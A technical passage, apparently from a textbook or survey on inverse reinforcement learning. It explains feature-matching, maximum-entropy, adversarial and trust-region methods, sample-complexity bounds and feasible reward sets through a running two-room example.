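Maximum margin planning compares whole policies but still adds a loss for every action that departs from the demonstration. Trajectory matching has no such loss because it compares only the totals of visits, features or paths. It solves the forward problem for a candidate reward, compares the agent's totals with the expert's, raises the reward for whatever the expert does more of, lowers it for whatever the expert does less of, and repeats. Solving the forward problem is the *inner loop*, as in Rust's bus study. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues object that this turns the relatively easy problem of imitation into a hard problem that the observer must solve repeatedly.

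### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features between 0 and 1, with weights $w^*$ whose absolute values sum to at most 1. A policy's return is then $w^*\cdot\mu$, where $\mu$ is its feature expectation from the usual starting states. Their projection algorithm keeps a point $\bar\mu$, a blend of the feature expectations of the policies found so far, and moves it towards the expert's point $\mu_E$:

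1. Pick any policy and set $\bar\mu$ to its feature expectation.
2. Set $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$. If the length of $w$ is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
3. Find an optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi(s)$ and compute its feature expectation $\mu$.
4. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$, and return to step 2.

The expert that starts in the cold room and picks its preferred action 80 per cent of the time has discounted visits of (1.2, 0.8) to the cold and warm rooms. If the first policy always stays, $\bar\mu$ is (2, 0) and the weights are −0.8 and +0.8. The optimal policy for these weights goes to the warm room and stays there, which gives (1, 1). The expert's point lies on the line between (2, 0) and (1, 1), so $\bar\mu$ reaches it in one step and the algorithm stops.

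The agent can achieve any such blend with a mixed policy, which picks one of the policies at random at the start and follows it for ever. If $\tilde\mu$ is the feature expectation of the final mixture, then

$$|w^*\cdot\tilde\mu-w^*\cdot\mu_E|\;\le\;\lVert w^*\rVert_2\,\lVert\tilde\mu-\mu_E\rVert_2\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length of $w^*$ is at most the sum of its absolute values. The argument works for every permitted $w^*$, so the agent earns nearly the expert's return under the true reward even though that reward is unknown. This imitation guarantee weakens gradually as the true reward departs from a weighted sum of the features.

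It guarantees nothing about the recovered reward, as Abbeel and Ng acknowledge. In the example, the final weights are zero because $w$ is the difference that remains. The mixture also behaves differently from the expert, although their average visits are the same. On one run in five the agent stays in the cold room forever, and on the others it goes straight to the warm room and never leaves.

As with SCIRL, using one feature per state-action pair makes the problem worse. With these features, the algorithm perfectly matches the feature expectations of the expert that never errs, but the reward it finds leads an agent to the cold room after the rewiring.

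The algorithm always terminates because each pass brings $\bar\mu$ closer to the expert. The new policy is optimal for $w$, so its point lies at least as far in the direction of $w$ as the expert's does. Some point on the line from $\bar\mu$ to this new point is therefore nearer to $\mu_E$ than $\bar\mu$ was. Abbeel and Ng bound the number of passes by a constant times $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) identifies the procedure as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimises a smooth function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. Here, each linear problem is a forward problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) uses this analysis to remove the logarithm from the bound.

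The observer also has to estimate $\mu_E$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

trajectories. For 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, this comes to about 19,000. In practice, Abbeel and Ng made do with far less. One of them drove for two minutes in a highway simulator with 15 features, in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced every style well enough to recognise. After 30 iterations they chose a policy by inspection. The weight on collisions behind the chosen policy was −0.08 for a careful driver, 0.23 for one who hit other cars on purpose, and 0.01 for one who ignored them. These weights make sense, though the theorem does not promise that they will.

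### A game against the worst reward

An agent that matches the expert does almost as well and also almost as badly. To remove the upper limit, Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a zero-sum game. The agent picks a mixed policy $\psi$, and an opponent picks the weights that make the agent look worst beside the expert:

$$v^*=\max_{\psi}\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi)-w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

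The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the observer must know which features are good and which are bad. Suppose the observer knows that warmth is good and cold is bad, but not how much each matters. The first feature is then the negative of the number of steps in the cold room, and the second is the number of steps in the warm room. The expert that errs a fifth of the time scores (−1.2, 0.8), and an agent that heads straight for the warm room scores (−1, 1). The agent scores 0.2 higher on both features, and because the weights sum to 1, its total reward is also 0.2 higher whatever the weights are.

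The MWAL algorithm starts with equal weights. After each forward problem, it shrinks every feature's weight by a factor that is larger the better the agent does on that feature relative to the expert. The number of forward problems grows with the logarithm of the number of features, $k$. Going from 10 features to 100 therefore doubles the number of forward problems, while the bound for the projection algorithm rises more than tenfold.

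An observer who does not know the signs can include each feature twice, once with its sign reversed, and add a feature that is always zero. The agent still does nearly as well as the expert but is no longer guaranteed to do better, because the opponent can always choose weights that give the agent no advantage. In either version, the weights describe the worst case for the agent rather than estimating what the expert wanted.

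### The maximum-entropy gradient

Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations, and the projection algorithm returns whichever one it happens to reach. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by a rule. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's features, they take the one with the highest entropy, since it expresses no preference beyond what the match requires. In a deterministic environment, a path $\zeta$ with feature counts $f_\zeta$ then has the probability

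$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'}}.$$

Finding the right $\theta$ amounts to making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. If their average feature count is $\tilde f$, their average log-probability is $\theta\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(\theta)$. The derivative of $\log Z$ is $\frac{1}{Z}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$, which is the model's own average feature count. The gradient is therefore

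$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta,$$

the expert's feature expectation minus the model's. It is zero exactly when the two match, so the imitation guarantee of Abbeel and Ng carries over. Because $\log Z$ is convex, there are no false peaks. Policy matching lacks this property because it scores choices separately. The log-probability of a single choice contains the values of the current and next states, and these cancel only along a whole path.

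In the two rooms, with discounted visits as features and all weights at zero, the model picks each action half the time. It visits the cold room 1.5 times and the warm room 0.5 times, against the expert's 1.2 and 0.8, so the gradient is −0.3 for cold and +0.3 for warm. A gradient step of size 1 raises the model's probability of choosing the warm room from 50 to 57 per cent. The updates continue until the weights differ by 2.77 and the model chooses the warm room 80 per cent of the time from either room. This single policy matches the expert's behaviour, so there is no need to choose at random between two policies that don't match it.

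Ziebart and colleagues compute the model's expected visits, which each gradient requires, in two passes. The backward pass adds up the exponentiated rewards of all continuations from each state, which gives the action probabilities. The forward pass follows those probabilities from the starting state to compute the expected visits. Each gradient step still requires solving a forward problem, because the backward pass computes the policy of a soft agent under the current reward.

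When transitions are random, they multiply each path's weight by the probability of its transitions, which they present as an approximation for environments where randomness hardly affects behaviour. The approximation is biased towards risky actions. If one action gives a reward of 2 for certain and another gives 0 or 4 with equal chances, the risky action has a probability of 79 per cent, because the average of $e^0$ and $e^4$ far exceeds $e^2$. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the bias to the entropy of whole paths, which includes the randomness of the environment. Causal entropy includes only the randomness of the agent's choices, and using it gives each action a probability of one half.

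The derivation with causal entropy starts from the constraint. Maximising the causal entropy $H(\pi)$ subject to $\mu(\pi)=\mu_E$ leads to the Lagrangian

$$H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big).$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$. The multipliers that enforce the match are therefore reward weights, and the expert's soft optimality follows from the matching problem and need not be assumed. *Dual ascent* alternates between solving the soft forward problem exactly and taking one step on $\theta$ in the direction $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that with random transitions the dual objective equals the likelihood only on average, up to sign and scale. In a finite sample, the two differ because of chance variation in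 the sampled transitions. The dual objective remains convex, but the negative log-likelihood need not be.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 12 weeks of location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations. To save time, they considered only a set of reasonably good paths for each trip.

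| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of distance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Choice model of policy matching and Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Same choice model, cheapest route under its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gains over the choice model are small but statistically significant. Ziebart and colleagues explain them with an example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Maximum entropy gives each route a third of the probability. The choice model splits the probability evenly at the first turn, so the route that branches off alone gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

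### Adversarial training

Solving a soft forward problem after every small change in the weights is feasible for a road map but too slow for most simulated robots. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL, 2016) takes only a few steps on the policy before changing the reward again. It trains a discriminator, a classifier whose output $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives $\log D(s,a)$ as its reward, improves its policy slightly, and produces new data for the discriminator. The discriminator can be a neural network, so nobody has to design features.

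If the expert and the agent supply equal amounts of data, the optimal discriminator is $D=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, where $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are the expert's and the agent's discounted visits to each state-action pair. The table shows its output in the two rooms, again for the expert that errs a fifth of the time.

| Agent's behaviour | s0, move | s0, stay | s1, stay | s1, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
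| Picks each action half the time | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Same as the expert's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GAIL's reward is a correction to the current policy, so it has no fixed meaning apart from that policy. At first the reward guides the agent towards the expert's choices. Once the agent has learned them, the reward is the same everywhere, so a new agent trained on it from scratch would learn nothing.

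Training can also be unstable, because the agent optimises a reward that changes as it learns. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that GAIL's results depend heavily on the balance between discriminator and policy training, and that GAIL typically fails when the discriminator becomes nearly perfect. They are promoting a rival method, but Swamy and colleagues also changed GAIL in several ways before using it as a baseline, including using a different measure of divergence and penalising steep discriminators.

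Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, tries to keep a usable reward by building the agent's policy into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

When the agent matches the expert, $D$ is one half and $f$ equals $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$. Unlike GAIL's reward, $f$ doesn't vanish. But it is the reward the soft inversion formula gives for $V=0$, which only copies the policy. AIRL therefore has a second version, with $f=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is the reward and $h$ absorbs the shaping. In the two-room example, this normalisation gives the reward that is 2.77 higher for the warm room than for the cold one. How well such state-only rewards transfer depends on the environment.

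### Starting the agent where the expert has been

Taking only a few optimisation steps per reward does not remove the need to explore. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent with $|A|$ actions and $T$ time steps needs on the order of $|A|^T$ interactions to reach a value that falls short of the expert's by no more than half the maximum value. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the difficulty with a tree of choices, in which an intermediate reward may put a bonus on the leaf that the expert reaches and on one other random leaf. With two branches at each of 20 steps, the agent has about a million leaves to search, even though the demonstrations already contain a path to one of the two bonuses.

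Swamy and colleagues reduce the number of interactions needed by starting the agent in states from the demonstrations. One of their algorithms learns a separate policy for each time step, working backwards from the last. Another learns a single policy by starting at a random point of a demonstration, taking a random action and then following the current policy to the end. For both algorithms, the number of interactions per iteration grows as $T^3|A|^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially in $T$.

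The loop still works with this shortcut, even though an agent trained only around the expert's states may miss the optimal policy for the proposed reward. Suppose the rewards come from a no-regret rule, one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the agent does as well as the expert under each reward in turn, its policies are guaranteed on average to do nearly as well as the expert under every reward in the class. This imitation guarantee does not show that the expert is optimal for any proposed reward, since the agent need not be optimal for one either.

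An agent that always starts from the expert's states gets little practice at recovering from its own errors, so its mistakes can add up. An average training error of $\bar\epsilon$ can reduce performance by up to $\bar\epsilon T^2$ over an episode, whereas with the full inner loop the loss is at most $T$ times its own training error. Swamy and colleagues therefore also mix starts from expert states with ordinary starts, in a method called FILTER. With 25 demonstrations per task, it found strong policies considerably faster than their improved version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks. Starting from expert states half the time worked best for walking robots, while always starting from them worked best for mazes, where exploration is hardest.

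FILTER needs an environment that can start in any chosen state. Most simulators allow this, but a physical robot usually doesn't. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) avoids the requirement by adding the expert's transitions to the stored experience the agent learns from. It also uses the expert's recorded next action to estimate the value of the expert's states. Both changes sped up learning on standard robot simulations, though the paper leaves their theory to future work.

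### Taking smaller steps on the reward

Another way to shorten the inner loop is to stop it early and then work out which reward the unfinished policy is optimal for. Diwan and colleagues do this in Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TRIRL). Suppose that $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for the current reward $r_i$, with an entropy weight of 1, and that the algorithm proposes the new reward $r_i+\epsilon u$. The agent does not optimise it fully, but searches only near $\pi_i$, with a penalty $\eta$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy $\pi$ departs from $\pi_i$. It maximises

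$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i+\epsilon u]+H(\pi)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_i)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_i+\epsilon u+\eta\log\pi_i]+(1+\eta)H(\pi).$$

By the soft inversion formula, $\log\pi_i$ is a shaped version of $r_i$, so replacing it with $r_i$ leaves the best policy unchanged. Dividing by $1+\eta$ then shows that the agent has found the soft-optimal policy for

$$r_{i+1}=r_i+\frac{\epsilon}{1+\eta}\,u.$$

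The policy is thus exactly optimal for a reward that takes a smaller step in the same direction, and TRIRL uses this as its new reward. If the proposal adds 1 to the reward for the warm room and $\eta$ is 3, the new reward adds 0.25. Each round starts with a policy that is optimal for the current reward, as in dual ascent, but the agent only has to search locally.

The direction $u$ is $\beta\log(\rho_E/\rho_{\pi_i})-r_i$, where $\beta$ is a large constant and a discriminator estimates the ratio. The reward therefore accumulates corrections from many rounds. Unlike GAIL's reward, it does not fade, because multiplying by $\beta$ turns even a slight remaining mismatch into a sizeable reward. If the calculations are exact, the dual objective improves in every round.

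An earlier method, in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), directly limits how much each update can change the reward. It maximises a lower bound on the likelihood near the current reward, so the probability of the expert's behaviour cannot fall. This guarantee assumes that the agent solves each forward problem exactly. The method stabilises the outer loop, which updates the reward, but does not shorten the inner loop, which solves the forward problem.

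Diwan and colleagues compared TRIRL with five other methods on eight simulated locomotion tasks, including a humanoid robot that learned to walk and run from motion-capture data. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, TRIRL averaged 0.79 over the middle half of the results, while GAIL, the next best method, averaged 0.33. This version of TRIRL enforces the limit on policy changes in every state, which departs slightly from the theorem. A version that follows the theorem more closely scored 0.63. GAIL still scored lower than TRIRL when given the same policy optimiser. In a separate comparison on five of the tasks, Successor Feature Matching matched TRIRL on one and scored lower on the other four.

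They also froze the learned rewards and trained new agents on them from scratch. On the four-legged Ant task, the return fell from 0.91 to 0.63 with TRIRL's reward and from 0.59 to 0.10 with AIRL's. TRIRL's reward evidently captures much more of the task, though not all of it. TRIRL used more graphics memory than GAIL (7.6 gigabytes against 1.1) and took longer per million steps on Ant (71 to 82 seconds against 51).

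### How fast the error falls with more demonstrations

Faster inner loops save computation, but demonstrations are often the scarcer resource. In Abbeel and Ng's bound, halving the tolerance takes four times as many trajectories, so the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$ in the number of trajectories $n$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour list several later results with the same rate, and prove that maximum-entropy methods can achieve $n^{-1}$ for some measures of error. They assume the following:

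- Episodes have a fixed, finite length, and the model's agent is soft-optimal with a fixed entropy weight $\sigma>0$.
- The reward is a weighted sum of $d$ bounded features, with bounded weights.
- Every change in the weights changes behaviour. One feature for each room would violate this, because adding the same amount to both weights has no effect. Fixing the cold room's reward at 0 solves the problem.
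- The number of trajectories exceeds a threshold, which is higher when some change in the weights barely affects behaviour.

The expert itself need not fit the model. In that case, $\theta_*$ stands for the best weights available, and the results measure the error relative to them. With high probability, and up to constants and a term that shrinks faster,

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta_*\rVert_{\mathsf H}^2\lesssim\frac{d_*}{n},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_{\hat\theta})\lesssim\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_{\theta_*})+\frac{d_*}{\sigma n}.$$

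Here $P$ is a distribution over whole trajectories, $\mathsf H$ is the curvature of the loss at $\theta_*$, and $d_*$ is an effective number of dimensions. The subscript $\mathsf H$ means the error in each direction counts in proportion to the curvature in that direction.

The faster rate comes from using the sampling error twice. Let $\Delta$ be the error in the expert's estimated feature expectation, which shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. The excess loss of the fitted weights is at most $(\hat\theta-\theta_*)\cdot\Delta$. Because the loss is curved around its minimum, a small $\Delta$ can move the minimum only a little, so $\hat\theta-\theta_*$ also shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ and the product shrinks as $n^{-1}$. Bounding $\hat\theta-\theta_*$ by a constant would give only the old $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

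The bound on the weights is for the *squared* error, so the error itself still falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and halving it takes four times the data, as before. The error in the weights can also be large even when the error weighted by the curvature is small. Suppose an expert makes a single choice between two actions, $\sigma$ is 1, and the only weight is the difference in their rewards. The curvature is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the better action. After 100 observations, the typical error in the weight is 0.25 if $p$ is 0.8, but 1.0 if $p$ is 0.99. The rate and the error in the weighted measure are the same in both cases.

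Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a lower bound that matches the rate for the weights up to logarithmic factors when the environment is deterministic and the expert fits the model. With random transitions, $d_*$ can exceed its deterministic value of $\sigma d$. They expect that maximising the likelihood would avoid this excess, but that problem is not convex, and nobody knows whether any practical algorithm achieves the best rate. The work is purely theoretical, and its bounds apply to the exact minimiser of the loss, so they exclude error from an unfinished inner loop.

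Behavioural cloning also achieves a rate of $n^{-1}$ when the expert's policy belongs to a simple enough class, so the faster rate is not unique to inverse reinforcement learning. By this measure, searching for a reward helps when a few features describe the expert's reward but the expert's policy is hard to describe directly.

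## Computing the whole set of rewards that fit

Most of the methods so far return one reward, which requires a choice between warmth and fines, whether deliberate or not. An observer can postpone that choice by computing the feasible reward set, which contains every reward for which the expert's policy is optimal. Ng and Russell described this set with inequalities that let an observer test a given reward but do not list the rewards that pass. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that generates all of them.

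### A formula for every member

Suppose a reward $r$ fits, and let $V$ be the expert's value function under it. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the expert's policy can expect $r(s,a)$ plus the discounted value of the next state. If the expert itself takes $a$, this total equals $V(s)$. If the expert avoids $a$, the total falls short of $V(s)$ by some amount $\zeta(s,a)\ge0$, since otherwise the expert could gain by deviating. Solving for the reward gives

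$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\}.$$

Conversely, any function $V$ and any non-negative penalties $\zeta$ produce a reward that fits. Under that reward, the expert's value function is $V$ and each deviation lowers the expected return by its penalty $\zeta$, so no deviation improves on the expert's policy. If every penalty is above zero, a deterministic expert's policy is the only optimal one.

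In the two-room example, the formula has four free numbers: the values of the two rooms, the penalty for staying in the cold room, and the penalty for leaving the warm one. The two penalties are equal in every row below.

| V(s0), V(s1) | Penalty | s0, move | s0, stay | s1, stay | s1, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
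| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200, 0 | 1 | 200 | 99 | 0 | −101 |

The rows are the reward that CSI derives from scores of 1 and 0, the warmth reward, the fines, the zero reward, and a reward that appears to strongly favor leaving the cold room.

A reward on the two rooms and two actions also consists of four numbers, so an optimal expert's behaviour fixes none of them and shows only which actions carry a penalty. Multiplying $V$ and $\zeta$ by the same positive number rescales the reward, and changing $V$ alone shapes it. Changing $\zeta$ alone changes how bad each mistake is, and a penalty of 0.01 in one room fits as well as a penalty of 100 in the other. Requiring the reward to depend only on the room removes much of this freedom, because both penalties must then equal half the difference between the rooms' values.

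The remaining ambiguity does no harm until something about the environment changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that data which cannot distinguish shaped rewards cannot guarantee transfer to another discount factor, however close to the original, unless the agent's actions have no effect on what happens next. The last row of the table shows why. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in the cold room forever earns 198 and leaving earns 200, so the expert leaves. At 0.51, staying earns about 202 and leaving still earns 200, so staying becomes the better choice.

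The same paper shows that a wide class of models of the expert are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer to other dynamics. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that every reward that fits the expert in the original environment also fits what that expert would do in the new one. They consider this unavoidable in their setting, because watching the expert doesn't reveal how bad the avoided actions are. The assumption is very strong, because the feasible set contains both the reward that the formula gives for any $V$ with zero penalties and the negative of that reward. One policy can be optimal for both in the new environment only if all actions tie there too, which they don't in the rewired rooms.

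### What soft experts add

A soft expert's frequencies show how large the penalties are. If the observer knows $\sigma$, the frequencies also fix the scale, leaving only $V$ free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the only rewards that fit a soft expert are those given by the soft inversion formula, one for each choice of $V$.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) compare sources of data and uses of a reward by their invariances, the changes to the reward that don't affect them. Shaping changes neither a soft expert's choices nor the optimal policy in the same environment, so those choices are sufficient for finding that policy. They are not sufficient for finding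 the optimal policy in the rewired rooms, which shaping can change.

Economists remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of an anchor action, but Cao and colleagues show that a second soft expert with the same reward can also remove it. Suppose one expert has a discount factor of 0.5 and picks its preferred action 80 per cent of the time, and another has a discount factor of 0.75. If both want warmth, the more patient expert picks its preferred action 89 per cent of the time, because it cares more about where it will be next. If both avoid fines, the rooms are equally good to be in, so the more patient expert also picks its preferred action 80 per cent of the time.

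In general, the observer writes the reward in terms of the first expert's unknown value function, then in terms of the second's, and sets the two expressions equal. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. Their solution is unique, up to a constant, if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. That means the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

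holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a shaping term, so the condition excludes any shaping, other than adding a constant, that neither expert's behaviour would reveal. When it holds, either exactly one reward fits both experts, up to an added constant, or none does.

Different discount factors are always enough in the two rooms, and so is the rewiring. But a change in the discount factor can cancel a change in the effects of actions. Suppose the second expert has a discount factor of 0.625 and lives in rooms where each action has the opposite effect one time in ten. Its greater patience offsets its weaker control, since 0.625 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. The observer learns nothing from this expert, because it picks its preferred action 80 per cent of the time whether it wants warmth or avoids fines.

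Near-misses are a problem as well. Cao and colleagues point out that estimation errors can swamp the answer when the equations are only just solvable. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts a number on this for experts in two environments. It measures the angle $\theta$ between the environments' sets of shaping terms, leaving out the constants that they share. If each expert falls short of optimal by at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under the recovered reward, an agent with that reward loses at most a constant times

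$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

under any dynamics whatever. This is a transfer guarantee, and its strength depends on the choice of environments. The original and rewired rooms are at an angle of 53 degrees, which multiplies the error by 5. If the second environment instead differs only in that actions have the opposite effect 1 per cent of the time, the factor is about 62,000. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the observer select the dynamics in which to watch the expert, within a budget, and assumes that the reward is linear in its unknown parameters.

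A deadline can replace the second expert. If the task ends after a fixed number of steps and the reward does not change over time, the observer can use the expert's behaviour near the end to tell immediate rewards from later ones. On the last step in the two rooms, an expert that wants warmth picks each action half the time, because it will never benefit from where the action leads. An expert that avoids fines still picks its preferred action 80 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions under which this determines the reward up to a constant, assuming the observer knows the reward for the final state. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay put at the start and reach every state within $d$ steps, $d+1$ steps are enough, which means two steps in the two rooms.

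### Measuring the error in an estimated set

The formulas above assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities. An observer who has to estimate them gets a slightly wrong set. To see how wrong, take a reward in the true set and use its $V$ and $\zeta$ with the estimated probabilities $\hat p$. The result belongs to the estimated set, and if the observer knows which actions the expert takes, it differs from the original by exactly

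$$\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(p(s'\mid s,a)-\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|.$$

If the observer believes that "move" works only 90 per cent of the time in the cold room, the warmth reward is off by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05 for that action. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues add a term for actions that the observer wrongly attributes to the expert. If the expert is deterministic, observing its action once in each state removes this term.

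The Hausdorff distance turns such differences into a distance between whole sets:

$$\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty,\;\sup_{\hat r\in\hat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\lVert r-\hat r\rVert_\infty\Big\}.$$

The Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated reward sets is the distance from the worst-matched reward in either set to its closest match in the other. Both directions are needed because an algorithm could otherwise return all rewards, which guarantees every true reward a match, or return only the zero reward, which is always in the true set.

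In 2023, Metelli and colleagues used this distance to establish how much data the problem needs. They consider tasks of $H$ steps with rewards between −1 and 1. These limits keep the distance between the sets at most proportional to the error in the probabilities. Without them, $V$ could be arbitrarily large, and even the smallest error would put the sets infinitely far apart.

This continuity disappears if the reward may depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state 50.1 per cent of the time and to a bad one otherwise, while the alternative leads to each half the time. A reward of 1 for the good state and −1 for the bad one explains the choice. If the observer estimates 49.9 per cent instead, a reward on states can explain the choice only if it ranks the bad state at least as high as the good one. The closest such reward to the original is 0 for both states,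 which is a distance of 1 away however small the estimation error. If the reward may also depend on the action, adding a tiny bonus for the expert's choice to the original reward is enough. Metelli and colleagues find the same failure when the reward must stay the same over time, and when the expert's action must win by a fixed margin. Restricting the reward to states, which separates warmth from fines in the two-room example, therefore also makes the set harder to estimate.

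### How many samples the set needs

The simplest setting gives the observer a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any chosen state, action and step. Metelli and colleagues prove that, to get within $\epsilon$ of the true set with probability at least $1-\delta$, every algorithm needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^3\,|S||A|}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+|S|\right)$$

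samples in some environment, even if it knows the expert's policy. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, $H^2$ replaces $H^3$. With 100 states, 5 actions, 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 3 per cent risk of failure, the bound with its constants comes to about 8.5 million samples, or 850 for each combination of state, action and step.

The proof combines two kinds of difficult environment. In one, a single action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state, and the observer has to find that action, which accounts for the term $\log(1/\delta)$. In the other, each action makes about half of the possible next states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely, and the observer has to learn the whole pattern, which accounts for the extra $|S|$. An ordinary planner only has to predict the average value of the next state under one value function,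 but the feasible set contains rewards for every value function.

Sampling every combination equally often, until the confidence intervals are narrow enough, matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do much better in the worst case, though some may in easier environments. TRAVEL, an algorithm that Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues introduced in 2021, directs its samples to the states and actions that matter most for planning in a known target environment. In a chain of 6 states with 10 actions, it reached near-optimal performance with fewer than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed better when there was little data.

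### Pessimism about what the data do not cover

Most observers can't query an expert in any state they choose. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) studies two more realistic settings. In the offline setting, the observer has a fixed set of recorded trajectories that include the expert's choice in each state visited. In the online setting, the observer can explore the environment and ask what the expert would do in the states the observer reaches.

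They treat the explicit formula as a function that maps each pair of $V$ and $\zeta$ to a reward, and estimate that function. They measure error by comparing the true and estimated rewards for the same pair, using the values that a policy obtains in the states it visits, so rarely visited states count for little. For a given way of comparing individual rewards, this error is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance.

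A small average error is not enough for planning, because an agent will seek out any action whose reward is much too high. Zhao and colleagues' offline algorithm, Reward Learning with Pessimism (RLP), therefore subtracts a further penalty $b$ that depends on how little data the observer has:

$$\hat r(s,a)=V(s)-\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi_E(a\mid s)=0\}-b(s,a).$$

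The task has a fixed length, so there is no discount factor. The notation omits the step index. The penalty shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of times the action appears in the data, and is proportional to $H$ for actions that never appear. Klein's heuristic for CSI also gave untried actions a low reward, but without a proof.

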